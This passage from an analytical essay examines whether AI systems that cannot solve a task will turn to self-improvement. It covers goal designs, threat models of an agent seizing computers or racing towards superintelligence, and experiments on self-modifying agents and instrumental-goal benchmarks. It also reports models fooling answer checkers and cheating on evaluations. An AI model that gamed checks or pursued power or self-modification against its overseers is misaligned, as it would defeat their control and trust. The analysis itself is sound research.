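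A bounded goal does not remove the pressure to improve if the system has achieved none of it so far. A system that wants one proof, and currently has no chance of finding it, can still gain everything it cares about by improving. Once it finds the proof, the pressure ends except for some checking, but by then it may already have taken other people's computers. Bounded goals therefore offer the most protection when the system can already achieve them, whereas the shortfall argument is about systems that cannot.

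Another approach is to give up maximising. The economist Herbert Simon suggested in the 1950s that an agent could *satisfice*, or accept any plan that is good enough. A satisficer that needs a 95% chance of making 32 paperclips can stop after the first batch, because its chance is already 99%.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that a satisficer, which accepts any plan that is good enough, may still become a maximiser. If it turned itself into a maximiser with the same goal, it would probably meet its own threshold, so that plan is acceptable too. Its rule does not exclude plans for being excessive. Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly remark that building a powerful agent to pursue the goal is a sure way to satisfice.

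How likely a satisficer is to become a maximiser depends on what other plans are available and how it searches. If 1,000 plans pass its threshold, ten of them involve becoming a maximiser, and it picks one at random, the chance is 1%. If it tries simple plans first, the chance may be lower, although changing a single line of code might count as simple. But when the system is stuck, no ordinary plan passes. If only those ten plans pass, the satisficer will choose one of them, just as a maximiser might. It could avoid this by lowering its threshold after repeated failures and settling for a partial result.

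### Goals that forbid self-change

Developers could also give the system a goal of avoiding self-change. Omohundro predicted that an intelligent system would get around a barrier to self-change, which is plausible if the barrier only blocks certain acts. Suppose a better version of a system would score 50 points more on its goal, but its developers forbid it to edit its own code. The system could still gain those 50 points if it found another way, such as writing a separate program to do the work. Each new rule blocks one method, so the developers have to think of every method before the system does.

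The pressure to self-improve is less plausible if the system itself dislikes being changed. An agent that gives its own redesign a value of −1,000 will not look for a way around that aversion to gain 50, because avoiding redesign is one of its goals. Tarsney allows for such aversions and says that they rule out certainty about what any agent will do. He adds that if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it. Developers know more than that about their own systems, since they can try to train in an aversion to self-change. They still have to define self-change broadly enough, because an agent that dislikes only edits to its own code may be willing to build a successor.

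Thorstad suggests a more general approach, in which a system estimates the probability that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic and multiplies the act's value by that probability. Suppose a secret redesign is worth 100 and has a 30% chance of being judged not catastrophic, while an ordinary plan is worth 40 and has a 95% chance. The redesign is now worth 30 and the ordinary plan 38, so the system chooses the ordinary plan. But if the system is stuck, the ordinary plan is worth nothing, so it chooses the redesign. It would still do so if the probability were squared, which Thorstad also mentions, because the redesign would be worth 9. His other suggestion is to ignore any act whose probability falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, the system would reject the redesign however badly it was stuck, provided that its estimate was honest and accurate.

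Yudkowsky has proposed removing the incentive for self-improvement instead of banning it. For example, a system's goal might be to give the best answer that its present software can produce by Friday. An answer from an improved version would not count, so the system would have no reason to look for loopholes in a ban. But it is hard to define exactly what counts as an answer from the present software. A program that learns as it works keeps changing, and a more capable successor could work out the answer and pass it to the old version to submit. In 2016, Benson-Tilsen and Soares called the removal of such incentives the key question and said that it was not yet clear how to do it.

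### An unbounded goal and a head start

None of these limits applies to Bostrom's strongest case, an agent with unbounded goals that could become the first superintelligence. With no equals to restrain it, such an agent might come close to what Tarsney calls absolute power.

Suppose an agent's goal is to fill as much space as possible with paperclips, and each star whose resources it controls adds the same value. If it stays as it is, it will control one star. If it becomes superintelligent with its goal intact, it will control 100 billion, roughly a low estimate of the number in our galaxy. Even if the chance of that is only one in a million, the attempt is worth 100,000 stars on average. An agent that wanted only 32 paperclips would gain almost nothing from the same opportunity.

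Such an agent would still prefer a safe improvement to a dangerous one. If it had no rivals, it could spend a thousand years looking for a way to keep its goal intact and lose very little of the future. But if another system were six months behind, it could lose nearly everything by waiting. Even if it had never failed at anything, it would then have reason to improve itself at once, at a risk it would otherwise refuse.

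## What AI systems have done with tasks beyond their ability

In several experiments, AI systems have made themselves better at tasks they could not do before. Whether that supports the shortfall argument depends on who decided the system should improve. The improvement is *built in* if the developers wrote a training procedure that runs regardless of what the system chooses. It is *assigned* if someone told the system to improve itself. It is *unprompted* if the system was working on something else and adopted improvement as a subgoal.

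The shortfall argument is a prediction about what a system will do without being told, so only cases where a system improves itself unprompted test it directly. Cases where the improvement was built in or assigned can still show whether a stuck system is able to improve itself, which is part of premise 4, and whether doing so lets it solve the problem.

### Practising on easier problems

Like Minsky's machine, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof has the job of proving theorems. It writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, one neural network translates a problem into Lean and another, the solver, looks for a proof. The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct proof and 0 for anything else.

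A solver can learn very little from such a reward when a theorem is too hard for it, because every attempt earns 0 and a near miss counts the same as nonsense. AlphaProof deals with this by practising on related problems. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the procedure, which has three main steps:

1. The solver trains on about 80 million general problems.
2. When it meets a difficult theorem, the system collects variants of that theorem.
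3. The solver trains again, this time only on the theorem and its variants.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four, enough for a silver medal. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), this took several days of computation, whereas human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Nature Asia (2025) reports that AlphaProof's developers acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problem. It is also unclear how much the practice helped, since several days of ordinary search might have found some of the proofs.

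Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), in *LADDER*, measured the effect of practice separately. They used indefinite integrals, which ask for a function whose slope is given by a certain formula. They collected 110 that GPT-4o could solve and a much smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, could not, so the small model started out in the position that premise 2 describes. Their procedure was as follows:

1. A model writes easier versions of ten of the integrals, then easier versions of those, until there are about 500 for each.
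2. The small model tries to solve these variants.
3. A program checks each answer by comparing it with a numerical calculation over five short intervals, and accepts it if the two differ by no more than 1%.
4. Training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones that passed.
5. The model takes a test on the other 100 integrals.

The model solved 1% of the test integrals before this training and 82% after it. Giving the untrained model ten attempts at each integral raised its score only to 2%. Training it on the ten hard integrals without the variants never raised its score above 3%, and the score fell to zero within 30 training steps.

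The training formula explains why the hard integrals were not enough. For each question, the model produces a group of answers, and the training compares the reward *r* for each answer with the rewards for the whole group:

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and answers with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, leaving aside a separate reward for using the right format. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, it has an *A* of about 2.65 and each wrong answer has an *A* of about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing about integration from that question. A model that is right 1% of the time will get all eight wrong about 92% of the time.

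So a system trained in this way can't learn to solve X just by trying it repeatedly. It needs a way to check its answers and some easier problems that lead towards X. Minsky's machine can check its answers, but there may be no series of easier theorems that leads to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Simonds and Yoshiyama sketch some variants of the twin prime conjecture, another famous open question, but their experiments cover only integrals.

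It can also be hard to tell which problems are easier. One of Simonds and Yoshiyama's examples starts with the integral of (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1). The first "simpler" variant is x²/(x⁴ + 1), and the next is 1/(x² + 1). The original's denominator is (x² + 1)², so the original simplifies to the second variant, and the first variant is harder than either. Simonds and Yoshiyama acknowledge that many variants were harder than their parents and that about 8% were effectively unsolvable. These variants wasted computing time but did little other harm, because the model got no reward for problems it could not solve.

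Simonds and Yoshiyama also tried a larger model on the 2025 qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, which has 20 integrals. It scored 50% at first and 73% after practising on variants of questions from earlier years. For each question it still got wrong, it then practised on about 800 variants of that question, which raised its score to 90%. They counted a question as solved if the model got it right at any point during this practice, which is more generous than allowing one attempt. But the practice did more than provide extra attempts, because the model solved more questions with it than with 100 attempts at each question and no practice.

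A model that had not trained on variants of the earlier exams solved none of those extra questions after the same practice. This fits the assumption behind the range from *r* to *x*, that a system must reach a certain level before it can improve itself, although more practice might have helped.

Simonds and Yoshiyama restored the model's earlier parameters after each question. Practice on individual questions got the model past problems that were too hard for it, but it was not self-improvement in the sense used here, which requires a lasting change. The changes from training on earlier exams did last, but the tests covered only integration. Neither AlphaProof nor these models chose to practise, because their developers had written a procedure that would have run the same way whether or not the models cared about mathematics.

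### Systems that are told to improve

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, told a system to rewrite its own code. Their system replaces the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with tests. It starts with a coding agent, which is a language model connected to tools for editing files and running commands. Each round has four steps:

1. The system selects an earlier version of the agent to modify.
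2. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that this version failed and proposes an improvement.
3. The selected version writes the improvement into its own code.
4. The new version takes a programming test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

The chance of selecting a version is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where α is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of working versions made directly from it. A version that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5 when nobody has modified it yet. After nine modifications its weight is 0.05, about the same as an unmodified version that solves only 20%. The system therefore keeps returning to weaker versions that it has not explored. Two ancestors of the best agent scored worse than the versions they came from, and a search that kept only improvements would have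 discarded them.

After 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Most of the changes were practical. For example, the agent learned to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

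These improvements were fairly general within programming. The agent that had improved itself on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. When Zhang and colleagues switched the language model in both agents to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scored 19% and the improved one 59.5%. Letting improved versions make the next changes also helped, since progress soon slowed when the original agent had to make all of them.

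The instructions to o1 are directly relevant to premise 3. They told it to start from a particular failure but propose a change that would improve the agent's "coding ability" in general, not just on that task. According to the shortfall argument, a system that fails at one problem will go on by itself to become more capable overall. Here, Zhang and colleagues ordered that step. Without the order, the agent might have written a fix for only the one task.

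The order also made sense for a system with many tasks ahead of it, but not for one with a single problem. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and $22,000. Suppose each additional solved task is worth $100. The improved agent solves 30 more tasks in every 100, so the run pays for itself after about 733 tasks, or later if the improved agent uses more computing power. Now suppose there is only one task and the original agent has failed at it. If the improved agent still solves everything the original could, it has about a three in eight chance of solving this task, which would have to be worth about $59,000 to justify the run.

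*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) puts the price of a SWE-bench run at about $13,000, both for its own method and for the Darwin Gödel Machine. In its best agent, one change to the testing logic added 22 percentage points, while three successive revisions of the editing tools added one, five and two points. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a later system that scored 78.3% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. That system used a different language model, so better self-modification does not explain all of the higher score.

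Another agent, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its tools while working on a software problem, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). This is closer to what the shortfall argument describes, because the improvement happens during a task, although the agent's developers designed it to work that way.

The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only the code around its language model. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model for future work because it needs so much computing power. AI companies have that computing power, and they assign their models work on new models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

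Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

In a more open-ended project, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They aimed to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. Anthropic acknowledges that the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models and that people chose the problem and decided how to score it.

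In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic sells Claude and used its own models to make these ratings. Some of its figures also measure progress poorly. For example, Anthropic says that the number of lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

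Even if the figures are right, they support Good's argument much more than the shortfall argument. Good's intelligence explosion hardly depends on whether the machine or its owner wants the next machine to be better. The shortfall argument requires the machine to want a better machine as a means to something else, but Claude is doing work that Anthropic gave it. Anthropic also says that Claude remains far behind people at choosing goals, and deciding to stop work on a problem and improve itself instead would be such a choice.

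### Systems that nobody told to improve

There is much less evidence about unprompted improvement. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, calls the empirical evidence for instrumental goals in general limited. InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025, is one of the few attempts to measure such goals. Its 76 tasks fall into six categories, which do not include self-improvement: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception.

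Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used this benchmark to follow one language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. GPT-4o scored how clearly each answer expressed the behaviour in question. After the model had trained on example answers, 19 of its 76 answers counted as instrumental. After it had trained on which of two answers is better, the number was 29. The model then trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The number rose to 35 early in this stage but had fallen to nine by the end. For a larger model in the same family, the number fell from 27 to 17 between the first stage and the last.

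If training systems to solve hard problems made them reliably adopt instrumental goals, we would expect the number to rise. But Alparslan and colleagues point out that a model has little reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown when a program only checks its mathematical answer. The measurements are also rough. Gemini 2.0 Flash, judging the same answers as GPT-4o, agreed with it on 88% of them at the end of training but only 55% at the peak.

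Some of the tasks strongly encourage the behaviour they are meant to detect. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and it is asked for any steps "that humans may not immediately notice", so a model that suggests a secret step is doing roughly what it was asked to do. In another, the model is told that its boss may replace it if he thinks the project will fail. In a third, much more neutral task, the model is asked how to deal with disagreements over the curriculum in an education programme.

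Alparslan and colleagues tested whether such wording could explain their results. They recorded whether each prompt sounded harmful, whether it served a good cause and whether it presented people as obstacles, and found that these features together explained only 15% of the variation in scores. Even so, a benchmark with leading prompts is a poor guide to what a model would do unasked, and the models that described a plan in an answer did not carry it out.

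In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) came closer to testing self-improvement by giving six language models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt. It could write a new version, try it out in test conversations, and then adopt it or declare that it was finished. In some runs, he told the models to create "a better version of yourself". In others, he told them to make themselves happier. In the "freedom" runs, he told them that they had no assigned goal and could do whatever they liked with the tools, including stopping at once.

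In all 18 freedom runs, the model adopted at least one new prompt. The experiment strongly encouraged this, because the only tools available were for rewriting the prompt, so the runs are weak evidence of unprompted self-improvement. The models were also not stuck on a problem, and the prompts they wrote repeatedly mentioned values such as honesty, clarity and curiosity. Such a prompt may change how a model behaves, but there is no particular reason to think it would let the model solve a harder problem.

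The instructions affected how long the models kept going. The models said they were finished in 15 of the 18 freedom runs, but in only 7 of the 18 runs in which they had to improve. The choice of model mattered more. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 said they were finished in all of their runs, while GPT-4o did so in one of its nine. Claude Opus 4.5 also rejected 72% of its own drafts, compared with under 4% for GPT-4o.

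Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 versions, and it still had not stopped. Many of the changes replaced one adjective with another, such as "Innovative" with "Pioneering", though the accompanying notes described significant improvements. A system that chose to improve itself as a means to a goal would have a reason to stop when the changes no longer helped, but GPT-4o kept rewriting as if by habit.

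AI systems that fail at a task sometimes look for a way around it. In the early integration experiments, Simonds and Yoshiyama found that models could fool the checking program with trivial answers, such as the integration symbol itself. The researchers had to add filters to stop this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In August, it described agents in a cyber evaluation that had also looked for ways around their task.

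This behaviour fits premise 5 quite well if the system's goal is a high score, because cheating is a means to that goal. It also shows why the conclusion doesn't follow, since a system that can get the score without the ability doesn't need to acquire it, and fooling a checker usually takes far less work than redesigning oneself. Cheating is another substitute for self-improvement, and a worrying one, because a system that never tries to become more intelligent may still be unsafe.

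### Few opportunities to self-improve

None of these experiments found a system that got stuck on some other task and decided to make itself more capable. This is not strong evidence against the shortfall argument, because most of the systems had no way to do so. In InstrumentalEval, a model can only write an answer. Stroganov's models could change only their instructions. A language model that answers questions through a company's website normally has no access to its own parameters or to the computers it would need to retrain them.

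Most tasks are also too short to justify self-improvement. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a person about 12 hours. The Darwin Gödel Machine took two weeks to improve itself, even without changing its parameters. The time required is enough reason to expect that a system with a day's work to do would not try to improve itself, though it might have strong reasons to on a longer task.

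We can learn little from such cases. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that failure creates a strong pressure to self-improve. If the pressure exists, a test in which the system has almost no access to itself has, say, a 2% chance of revealing it. If the pressure doesn't exist, no test will find it. After 20 such tests with no sign of self-improvement, we should still put the probability of a strong pressure at 40%. A single negative result from a test with a 50% chance of revealing the pressure would lower the probability to 33%, a bigger drop than all 20 weaker tests produced together.

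A good test would give a system a task it can't do, plenty of time, and access to its own training code and some computers, all inside a secure environment. The instructions would describe the task and the available resources but not suggest self-improvement. Other systems of the same kind would get tasks they can already do, so that the researchers could tell whether failure made a system more likely to try to improve itself.

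Suppose the system retrains itself in 30 out of 100 runs with a task it cannot solve. If it also does so in 29 out of 100 runs with easy tasks, its failure had almost no effect, and Omohundro's argument about long-term benefits is a better explanation. If it does so in only two of the easy runs, failure probably created the pressure to retrain. The researchers could then repeat the hard runs but give the system a specialised program that solves the task. If the number fell from 30 to three, the system had been retraining itself mainly because it had no easier way to finish the task.
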